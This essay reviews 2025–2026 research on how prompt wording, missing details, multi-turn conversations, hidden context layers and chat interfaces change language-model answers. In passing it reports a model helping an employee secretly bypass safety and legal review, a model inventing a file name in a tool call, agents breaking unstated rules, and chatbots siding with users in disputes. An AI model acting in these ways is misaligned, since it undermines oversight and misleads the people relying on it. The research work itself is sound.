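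Politeness matters much less on exam questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten runs of GPT-4o on 570 questions, with average accuracy of 88.6% for flattering prompts and 88.5% for very polite ones. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs in the same tone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tests GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and finds that rudeness lowered accuracy on some humanities questions for two of the three, but the effect largely disappeared when results from all subjects were pooled. Unlike a patient's tone, which affects how the symptoms are described, a rude phrase added to a multiple-choice question doesn't change the question itself.

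Small details of a real prompt can affect a model's answer even when the prompt looks tidy. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts drawn mostly from WildChat and sampled 30 answers to each version. When asked to explain a script, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 answers.

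Most of these experiments use artificial mess, which can differ from the real kind. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a system that rewrites prompts in the style of different users. It started prompts in lower case and omitted the final full stop about as often as real WildChat users do, but it used greetings, slang, emoji and repeated punctuation several times as often as those users do. Human raters in *It's How You Ask* (2026) also judged machine-rewritten WildChat prompts less realistic than genuine ones. Exaggerating users' styles may also exaggerate the effects, so the measured drops may overstate the losses in deployment.

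### Tests with one wording per question

Benchmark scores also depend on the benchmark's wording. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) reports that rewriting the questions in a range of benchmarks raised accuracy by 13 points on average. In *AlienBench* (2026), where models invent alien creatures, the ranking of models was only partly the same across different wordings of the prompt.

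*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%.

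The drop doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that variants may also change the objects or the layout. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

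Still, the exam helps distinguish occasional failures from consistent ones, which a single try at a single wording can't do. A score of 97% could mean that a model fails every question 3% of the time, or that it always fails the same 3% of questions. Retrying would usually help a user in the first case, but never in the second. The five best models solved every family at least once, so their failures came mostly from inconsistency.

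As with a judge's errors, adding more questions averages out the effect of random differences in wording, but not the effect of a style that every question shares, such as tidy exam English. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points, so if a fifth of patients wrote that way, a test written entirely in neutral prose would overstate the model's accuracy by about two points.

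## What happens when users leave out what the model needs?

A typo usually leaves a request's meaning intact, but an omission can leave several meanings open. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a test of agents, distinguish three kinds of gap. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the material and background the model needs to produce it, and the constraints are the limits on what the model may do along the way. An invented request from a choir's treasurer shows all three:

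| What is missing | Request |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Email a reminder to every choir member in members-2026.xlsx who hasn't paid this year's fee. Check with me before you send anything." |
| Goal | "Some choir members in members-2026.xlsx haven't paid this year's fee. Can you deal with it? Check with me before you send anything." |
| Context | "Email a reminder to everyone who hasn't paid. Check with me before you send anything." |
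| Constraint | "Email a reminder to every choir member in members-2026.xlsx who hasn't paid this year's fee." |

Without the goal, the agent might write reminders, add up the debt or remove the non-payers from the list. Without the context, it might use last year's file. Without the constraint, it can follow the message exactly and still email forty people in words the treasurer would not have approved. Information can also be present but ambiguous, as when the treasurer writes "the members list" and the folder contains two.

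### How often real requests are incomplete

Estimates of how many requests leave out information the model needs range from about a quarter to three quarters, probably in large part because researchers use different thresholds. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, had a language model sort 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model classified more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning that a good answer was difficult without the missing facts. In one, the user asked why a friend barely talked to them any more. The model put requests with minor gaps, which can still be answered well, in a separate class.

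*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar exercise with only two labels, "correctly specified" and "underspecified". GPT-4o labeled more than 75% of 500 English requests from WildChat as underspecified. In both studies, a model judged only the text, and nobody asked the users what they meant.

Users' own corrections are better evidence. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. In 203 cases, a researcher reworded the first query after seeing an answer, and in 176 of these the final query contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked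 a preference about the answer. But the sample covers only three people and leaves out queries that worked the first time.

Benchmark questions can also leave out necessary information. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier labeled 15.9% of questions in TriviaQA and 53.4% in FRAMES, both popular benchmarks, as underspecified. The question in the paper's title is underspecified because it names neither a sport nor a year. A benchmark still records one correct answer to such a question, so a model that chooses another sensible reading is marked wrong.

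### One instruction in several pieces

Users often supply the missing details later in the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested whether models can use these details by splitting each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One is a math problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. The other pieces supply the rate, the target and the melting.

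GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and has access to all the pieces of information. It reveals at most one per turn, reworded to suit the conversation. The model under test gets no warning that more details are coming. The system extracts and scores each full answer the model gives. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, so the model often has several attempts.

Laban and Hayashi compared these conversations with two single-prompt versions. One was the original instruction, and the other listed all the pieces in one message, to check that splitting hadn't lost any information. They ran 15 models ten times on each version of each instruction, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the listed version scored 95.1% as high as the original, while the split conversations scored 39% lower. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, got these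 scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Primary-school sums | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

The snowball problem shows how this can happen. A model given only the rate and the target may answer three hours (60 ÷ 20). When it is told that eight snowballs melt every hour, it should start again and answer five hours (60 ÷ 12). Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their earlier wrong answers. In a translation task, where a model could translate each new piece without revising the rest, the two models they tested showed no real loss in performance.

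A lower average can mean that a model has lost the ability to solve a task or that it solves the task less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi measured best-case ability as the 90th percentile of the scores from each instruction's ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered best-case ability by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. After the split, good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

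Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only six when the instruction comes in pieces. Its average falls from 100 to 60, its best case stays at 100, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. On a task scored as right or wrong, the best case would still be 100 if the model succeeded in only two runs out of ten. The small fall in ability therefore shows that models can sometimes solve the split tasks, but they may do so much less often than before.

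GPT-4o's unreliability was still around 30 points with the randomness setting at zero for both the model and the simulated user. Repeating the information helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the original instruction, 59.1 when the user gave the instruction in pieces, and 76.6 when the user also restated everything in a final message.

Laban and Hayashi say their conversations don't represent real ones. The simulated user always states the general aim first and is ready to supply every detail, whereas a real user may misunderstand a term, give up in frustration or want something impossible. The researchers believe the losses in real conversations are probably larger, but they concede that revealing information in such tiny pieces, one at a time, could be unrealistically hard on the models.

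To check this, they made several versions of each of 31 instructions, split into anywhere from two to eight pieces, and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable when an instruction was split into just two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference. So the drop in reliability doesn't depend on the pieces being tiny, at least for these two models, which are now old. The test doesn't show how models perform when a user notices a wrong assumption and objects.

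The 39% loss on these conversations can't be applied directly to deployment traffic, because most WildChat conversations have only one exchange and many requests have no serious gap. For example, if a model scored 90 on complete requests and 60 on critically incomplete ones, and 23% of its traffic was critically incomplete, its overall score would be about 83.

### Passive users and users who change their minds

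Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the breakdown partly on the simulated user. They argue that it is reasonable for a model to guess early, since people generally prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions. But the simulated user supplies the next detail without correcting a wrong guess, and the model treats the lack of correction as agreement.

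Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second model that rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request for the assistant. The rewriting follows a short list of rules, which a model drew up by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions that had succeeded. GPT-5.2 scored above 90% when given the full instructions at once but 48.5% when given them in pieces, even though the pieces came in a logical order. Rewriting raised its score to 72.6%, recovering a little over half the loss. For GPT-4o-mini, a tool that just stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised the score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while rewriting raised it to 73.9%.

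These results suggest that models mostly misread what the user wants rather than simply forgetting what the user told them. They don't establish that passive users cause the problem, because Liu and colleagues never tested a user who objects. The rewriting model also worked from the same conversation as the assistant, so a better assistant could have used the same information.

Real users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took benchmark questions and invented earlier turns that lead up to each one. The user may reveal a detail late, revise a detail or switch to a related task. Each kind of change happens twice, and the last turn always leads to the original question, so the benchmark's answer key still applies.

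GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on primary-school sums and from 80% to 71% on database queries. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest relative drop on these two tasks, about 30% on database queries. Some drops on web search and coding were much larger, but several agents fell to zero on coding at least partly because they used up their permitted tool calls. GPT-5.5 fell only from 86% to 80% on coding, a difference of three tasks out of 50.

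Late details alone did little harm on the sums when Tack and colleagues tested GPT-5.1. It scored 98.0% on complete questions, 97.0% when two details came late and 87.0% when the user switched tasks twice. But GPT-5.2 dropped from 94.5% to 69.6% on sums from the same benchmark when Liu and colleagues used the original splitting method. GPT-5.2 is the newer model, so the difference probably comes from the set-up rather than from improvements in the models. Tack and colleagues revealed fewer details late and introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may have prompted the model to reconsider.

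Losses also vary with the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split each of 750 questions across several messages and gave the models a search system. Each question required facts from several documents. Across ten models, answer quality fell by 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%, less than half the increase in the original study.

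### Real questions and realistic tasks

Unlike the split instructions, the questions in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) came from real users. The study started with 86,052 questions that people had posted with pictures in Korean online communities, and kept 653. A model then rewrote each question to state what the writer had left implicit, and people checked the result. One person had removed a hook and asked how to take out the part that remained. The rewritten question describes the part as a metal fitting left on the ceiling by a white hook.

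Rewriting the questions raised the scores of six models by between 7.8 and 21.7 points. GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the small model GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Rewriting helped GPT-5 more than web search, which raised its score on the original questions by 7.6 points. This is strong evidence that wording matters on real questions, but part of the gain comes from giving the model information it was being tested on recognizing, because the rewrites describe what the picture shows and sometimes name the product or game. Choi and colleagues had also removed questions that strong models answered easily, so 48% isn't GPT-5's typical score on questions from such communities.

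*AM-Bench* shows that how much an incomplete prompt hurts an agent's performance depends on the kind of gap. Huang and colleagues wrote a complete version of 48 agent tasks and six incomplete versions of each, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. They paired five models with four harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's context and tools, and ran every combination three times. An agent succeeded only if it completed the task and obeyed the constraints of the complete version, including any it had never seen.

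| Version of the task | Completed | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a clear goal seldom finished. Without clear context, they also used about 60% more tokens than on the complete version, probably because they searched and compared possible sources. Agents could still finish when constraints were missing, but every completed run broke a rule. Missing constraints are the worst gap for the choir's treasurer, because nothing looks wrong until members start replying.

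The tasks behind the zero included tempting tools that the full instructions prohibited, so an agent that didn't know the rule could easily break it. The figure shows what happens when a hidden rule matters, but it doesn't measure how often real requests hide one. The ranking of models also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna took the top two places on complete tasks and the bottom two on the average of the incomplete ones, so a test with complete instructions could lead a company to choose the wrong model.

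Incomplete requests harm research reports in subtler ways. Wen and colleagues removed scope, technical terms or preferences from almost 900 benchmark queries, then gave the original and edited versions to three deep research agents. To check that the edits were realistic, they made similar ones to the junior researchers' final queries. GPT-4o could tell these edited queries from the researchers' real first attempts only 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another.

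Reports on the incomplete queries met the original need less well, especially when the query lacked the scope or the technical terms. Their citations were about as sound as those in reports on the complete queries, so a reader who checks the references may not notice that a report answers a broader question than they intended.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, and none reached 15% on WildToolBench, a set of 256 conversations that each contain four tasks. Language models wrote the test conversations by following patterns from real user logs, and people checked them. In these conversations, users leave details in earlier turns, combine several simple requests, and move in and out of small talk.

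The 15% refers to whole conversations, in which the model must get all four tasks right. The best model completed 61% of the individual tasks, so it would get all four right about 14% of the time (0.61⁴) if successes were independent. That model got 78% of first tasks right but only 50% of fourth ones, so later tasks seem to be harder. The newest models in the published results, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and the best score may be much higher now.

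### Gaps that models fill correctly

Many omissions do no harm, because the model does what the user would have asked for anyway. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, listed 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of application, including that a travel adviser should warn people about the weather. They built prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as the weather warning.

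Models were less consistent at guessing unstated requirements than at following stated ones. When a developer replaced one version of a model with the next, performance was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% on an unstated requirement as on a stated one. But models also follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. GPT-4o and a Llama model met 98.7% of requirements on average when given one at a time, but when the prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the Llama model 79.7%. Yang and colleagues got better results with a program that chose which requirements to state, and it also shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

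The study covered instructions that developers write once for many users, and models from 2024 and early 2025. A person making a single request seldom has 19 requirements and can correct the model's bad guesses. Still, the finding helps explain how three quarters of requests can be underspecified while people keep using chatbots. It also means that a longer rewrite of a prompt isn't necessarily better.

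### When to ask and when to assume

A question is worth asking when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and c is the time and effort the user needs to answer. Suppose the choir has two membership lists, and the agent has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one. If the mistake would mean half an hour spent apologizing, the expected loss is three minutes, so a question that takes twenty seconds to answer is well worth asking. The agent shouldn't ask whether to begin the email with "Dear" or "Hi", because the treasurer can change that when checking the draft.

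Models tend to ask too few clarifying questions. Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually answered directly even when a request had critical gaps. They suggest that training is partly responsible, since the people who rate replies often see only one turn. A guess can look helpful to these raters, but they don't see the next turn, where a question would show its benefit. On the WildToolBench tasks that called for a question, the best model overall succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5 only 32%.

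Models often compromise by stating an assumption, but this may not improve the answer. The deep research agents mostly didn't flag missing information, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of four comparisons, those reports lost more quality than reports by agents that had flagged nothing. The agents may have flagged mainly the worst gaps, so the assumptions themselves may not have caused the greater loss. Provisional answers carry another risk because models rely on their own earlier attempts. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to put everything into one message and start again, as most WildChat users who revised a story prompt already did.

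An agent can fill some gaps by looking up the missing detail. If it opens the choir's folder and finds only one list for 2026, it doesn't have to guess or ask which list the treasurer means. But the folder won't show whether the treasurer wants a friendly reminder or a final warning. When only the user knows the missing detail, *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about documents, recommends that the model name it, offer several interpretations or list the options. Such replies are easier to answer than a bare request for more information.

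Missing constraints are the hardest case, because the agent may see no gap to ask about. Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by giving each run that asked a question the same system's average result on the complete task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Because an agent can't rely on noticing such gaps, it should always check with the user before any step that is hard to undo, such as sending forty emails. Some requests call for both an answer and a question. For the father with the unnamed blood-pressure tablets, the model should ask what the tablets are and say that he should take no more ibuprofen until someone has read the packet.

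## What does the model receive besides the user's own words?

The user's new message is only the last part of the model's input, and often the smallest, so a request that looks incomplete on its own can still give the model enough information. For example, a choir treasurer might write "Email a reminder to everyone who hasn't paid." This is clear if the treasurer attached this year's members' list, and safe if the product has stored a rule about checking before it sends anything.

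Two invented inputs show how the layers add up. In the first, a tenant uploads a lease and types "can they put the rent up before march?" In the second, a programmer who has spent an hour with a coding agent types "still failing on the login page, same error". The token counts are plausible but made up:

| Layer | Document question | Coding session |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2,500 | 4,000 |
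| Stored memory, preferences or project notes | 200 | 1,500 |
| Tool definitions (what each tool does and how to call it) | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Earlier turns | 600 | 20,000 |
| Pasted or attached material | 14,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool results, such as the contents of files | 0 | 80,000 |
| New message | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 20,312 | 118,512 |

The new message makes up about one token in 1,700 of the first input and one in 10,000 of the second. It matters more than its size suggests because it specifies what the model should do with everything else. But the other layers can change the right answer. For example, the lease may allow an increase in February, or the system prompt may prohibit legal advice.

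A typical benchmark call sends one question through a model's programming interface (API), with no memory, tools, earlier turns or product instructions. But the tester may still not control the whole input. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) notes that providers can add safety instructions and tool descriptions that the calling software has no access to. The coding agent it describes therefore uses the provider's token counts, instead of its own estimates, to track how much of the input limit it has used.

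### How large real inputs are

The best evidence on size comes from serving traces, which are records of requests sent to the computers running a model. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent to the hosting platform Chutes between April 2025 and April 2026. Their totals average about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request.

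That input is about 20 times as long as the average user message in WildChat. Not all of the extra length comes from hidden layers, because each request also repeats the earlier conversation, and many of the platform's users probably run applications or agents instead of typing into a chat window. In the last two months of the trace, most requests reused either nearly all of an earlier input or almost none of it, as expected if each either continued a conversation or started a new one.

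Evidence on whether inputs are getting longer is mixed. The introduction to the Chutes study describes a shift towards longer inputs, but the monthly median stayed broadly stable, in the thousands of tokens. Newer users did send longer inputs than earlier ones. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It found that the average prompt and reply together grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. The study comes from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but an independent trace also suggests that inputs have grown. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.48 billion requests to another platform and found far more very long inputs than in an earlier public trace.

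A few applications can dominate such figures. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service. For one model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and a single client can be a company's entire chatbot. When a big client becomes more active, the average input changes even if no user writes differently. Average input length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 within a day. Shared system prompts and templates also distorted the distribution of input lengths for specialised models.

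*FineServe* reports that requests about law, finance and health clustered at particular lengths, while writing and role-play requests varied widely in length. Fixed templates with a short question inserted would produce clusters like these.

Templates may also distort studies of what people ask for. The automatic labels in *FineServe* and *State of AI* depend on a Google tool that reads only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or about 250 tokens of English. If those characters belong to a system prompt or a pasted contract, the label may describe the application or the document instead of the user's question.

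Coding agents receive much more. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median model call contained about 119,000 tokens of stored history and 875 new tokens. The user probably wrote few of the new tokens, because about nine in ten calls followed a tool result rather than a user message. The median call makes the typical session look longer than it is, because long sessions contain most of the calls and half of all sessions had only one user request. The developers also used the agents for research, so other programmers' sessions may look different.

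An agent's total input can be far larger than the amount of material it works with. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, adds up the input over every call, so the original task counts again each time. If the first call contains a tokens and each later call adds d more, then n calls use

total input = n × a + d × n(n − 1) / 2

If the first call contains 20,000 tokens and each later call adds 1,000, the 80th call contains only 99,000 tokens, but all 80 calls together contain 4.76 million. Doubling the number of calls more than triples that total.

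These traces count tokens but don't record where the text came from, so they can't be used to work out what share of conversations contain pasted text, files or code. Image inputs are easier to separate. Xiang and colleagues found that requests to one image-reading model ranged from mostly text to mostly image, and that the images from one of its largest clients were all the same size, about 1,200 tokens each.

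### The same questions through an API and a chatbot

Chat products add layers around a question that an API call lacks, so the same question may get different answers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested this on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They compared seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes.

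One program entered each question into a new chat in a web browser, using paid accounts, while another sent it to the API within seconds. The researchers repeated this five times per question and graded both sets of answers with the same software. They turned off memory and chat history, turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude, and added a request not to search the web to every Gemini prompt. The browser program avoided pasting because one product turned long pasted text into a file attachment, which would have moved the question into a different layer.

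Six of the nine benchmarks were standard tests, from which Wang and colleagues used 858 especially informative questions. They added 200 questions each from BBQ and AA-Omniscience, and 100 pairs of stories from AITA. Averaged over the seven systems, the scores were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | Primary-school sums | 98.7% | 97.0% |
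| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| WinoGrande | Filling a gap using common sense | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert factual knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever asks | 79.1% | 67.2% |

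The chat products scored 3.4 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Every system did worse in its chat product, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). AITA accounts for much of the average gap, which is about 2.4 points over the other eight benchmarks.

The AITA stories come from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each pair contains a post whose author other users judged to be in the right, and a version told from the side of the other person, who was in the wrong. A model fails the pair if it tells both authors that they did nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% in the chat product. A researcher who tested only the API would underestimate how often the chat product agrees with its users.

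Some scores were higher in the chat product than through the API. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored about three points higher in ChatGPT on HellaSwag and 2.5 points higher on BBQ. The API and product rankings also differed, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by 5.1 points on WinoGrande through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the chat product. The order changed most on tests where all the systems scored similarly.

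The products were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, about as much as GPT 5.4 Thinking lost in ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues therefore liken the loss to downgrading a full model version, which goes too far. The 4.5-point average doesn't account for the direction of each difference, and the newer version scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks.

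The cause of the gap between the products and the API is still uncertain. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight. There were no significant differences between accounts, and the time of day explained almost nothing. The researchers couldn't confirm that each product used exactly the same model as the API, so different models may explain some of the gap. Hidden filters or undisclosed routing could also contribute.

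This experiment compared two inputs with memory, files and tools turned off, so both contained less than a model usually receives. Ordinary use adds these back, and the gap there could be larger or smaller than 3.4 points.

### Changing one layer at a time

The system prompt is the easiest hidden layer to test, because copies of the major products' prompts circulate publicly. Wang and colleagues added these copies to API calls for five of the systems. Consistency fell almost to the level of the chat products, but the accuracy gap didn't close. Some of the largest effects on individual scores were:

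| System and benchmark | API | API with system prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (fast), AITA | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, AITA | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |

On AITA, the added prompt made Gemini and GPT 5.4 more likely to side with the user, but it made Opus less likely to, which moved Opus's score further from that of the real product. The published prompts may be incomplete or out of date, or something else in the product may counteract their effects. Either way, adding a published system prompt to an API call isn't enough to reproduce a chatbot faithfully.

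A single line in the system prompt can change what a model does. In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight. Their experiments traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, the system prompt required the model to reply with "NO other text", and the model invented a file name for a tool call. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Karvonen and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they don't indicate how often one line has such an effect.

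Tool design may matter less, at least for whether a coding agent finishes its task. *The Devil Is in the Interface* reports broadly similar success rates when agents received differently organised tools. But the experiment deliberately kept the tools' abilities close to those of a plain command line, so it provides little evidence about the effect of giving an agent new abilities or removing existing ones.

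Experiments can also mix up the layers by accident. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a test that gives project notes to Claude Code and Codex. The notes go into Claude Code's system prompt, but at the start of the user's message for Codex, which has no equivalent setting. If the notes help one agent more than the other, the difference could come from the agent or from where the notes appear.

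Earlier turns can lower accuracy even when they contain nothing false, as the experiments with split instructions showed. Small details of pasted material matter too, as the renamed inputs in Gemma's script showed. A tester could study the tenant's lease in the same way, adding unrelated pages while keeping the question and the rent clause fixed. If accuracy fell, the extra pages would be the cause, because the model would need the same clause every time. Moving the question from the end of the document to the beginning would test the effect of position separately.

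### What public chat logs leave out

Chat logs such as WildChat preserve text that users paste into their messages, but they contain little of the other material a current product gives the model. Their conversations mostly come from simple chat pages, without stored memory or a long series of tool calls. Shared links also leave out some of this material, because they show only what the user saw, which doesn't normally include the system prompt or tool definitions.

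Coding benchmarks supply tools and files, but usually for one isolated task. Zhu and colleagues cite a Terminal-Bench task in which an agent must write a statistical routine. In a real project, that would be one request among many, and the agent would start with the history of the earlier ones. Some benchmarks also restrict the tools, for instance to only a command line, which changes how the agent works.

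Serving traces cover real products and agents but leave out the text. The Chutes trace records times, token counts and anonymous user numbers. Zhu and colleagues removed the messages and tool results from their public data to protect privacy, and kept only the number of characters. An outsider can learn that a model received 119,000 tokens before a request, but can't send those tokens to another model. Even with the full text, replaying an agent's session would require rebuilding the files and tools it used.

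This leaves outsiders with few ways to check whether findings from short prompts hold in long sessions. A model that asks a sensible question in an empty chat may not ask it after 100,000 tokens of code. The same model may also leave out a warning it would give a new user because a stored preference calls for brief answers. To test for such changes, researchers need the same inputs with and without these layers.

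A complete transcript can also differ from what the model received. When a session grows too long, coding agents replace the history with a summary, which happened at least once in 9.7% of the sessions in *TraceLab*. Suppose the treasurer begins a long session with "Check with me before you send anything", and the summary omits it. Anyone reading the transcript would think the agent had ignored the instruction, although it was no longer in the agent's input.

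## Do tests translated from English show how models treat people who write in other languages?

Tests translated from English only partly show how models treat people who write in other languages. They usually rank models roughly correctly, but they are a poor guide to how well a model works in a particular language. They also leave out the mixed languages and improvised spelling that many people use every day.

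By June 2026, people who mainly wrote in a language other than English made up over half of ChatGPT's active users, according to OpenAI. The leading languages were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. OpenAI assigns each person the language they use most, so someone who writes six messages in English and four in Hindi counts as an English user. Google counts conversations instead, and Iscenko and colleagues found 143 languages in its conversational products. Public chat logs contain much more English:

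| Source | What it counts | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and AI Mode, April 2026 | Conversations | just over a third | 12% |
| WildChat | Turns | 53% | 2.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Turns | 78% | 2.4% |
| ShareGPT | Turns | 92% | 0.3% |

Chinese and Russian make up another quarter of *WildChat*, probably because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia and the free site required no account. Arabic and Portuguese together make up almost 13% of Gemini conversations, so a researcher who samples from *WildChat* will probably get too little of both.

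This matters more because people mostly don't switch to English for important things. Iscenko and colleagues found that in countries where English isn't the main language, 14% of work conversations were in English, compared with 13% of other conversations.

Popular benchmarks cover many languages, but mostly by translating the same English questions. For example, the reading test Belebele exists in 122 languages, and the MMLU knowledge test in at least 42.

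### What happens to a question in translation

Researchers usually test models in other languages by running an English benchmark through a translation program. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) presents a more carefully translated version of MMLU, with professional translations and corrections in 14 languages, volunteers' translations in 11 and only machine translation in 16.

A translation can give away the answer to a test question. For example, an English question might say that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because one of the two is too large, and ask which. In Ukrainian, "trophy" is masculine and one common word for "suitcase" is feminine, so the ending of "large" reveals the answer. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes this problem in WinoGrande, the common-sense test. Better translations raised a small model's scores on every benchmark in the study, most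 of all on WinoGrande. Removing a clue should make a test harder, so the old translations probably had other faults that lowered the model's scores by more than the clues raised them.

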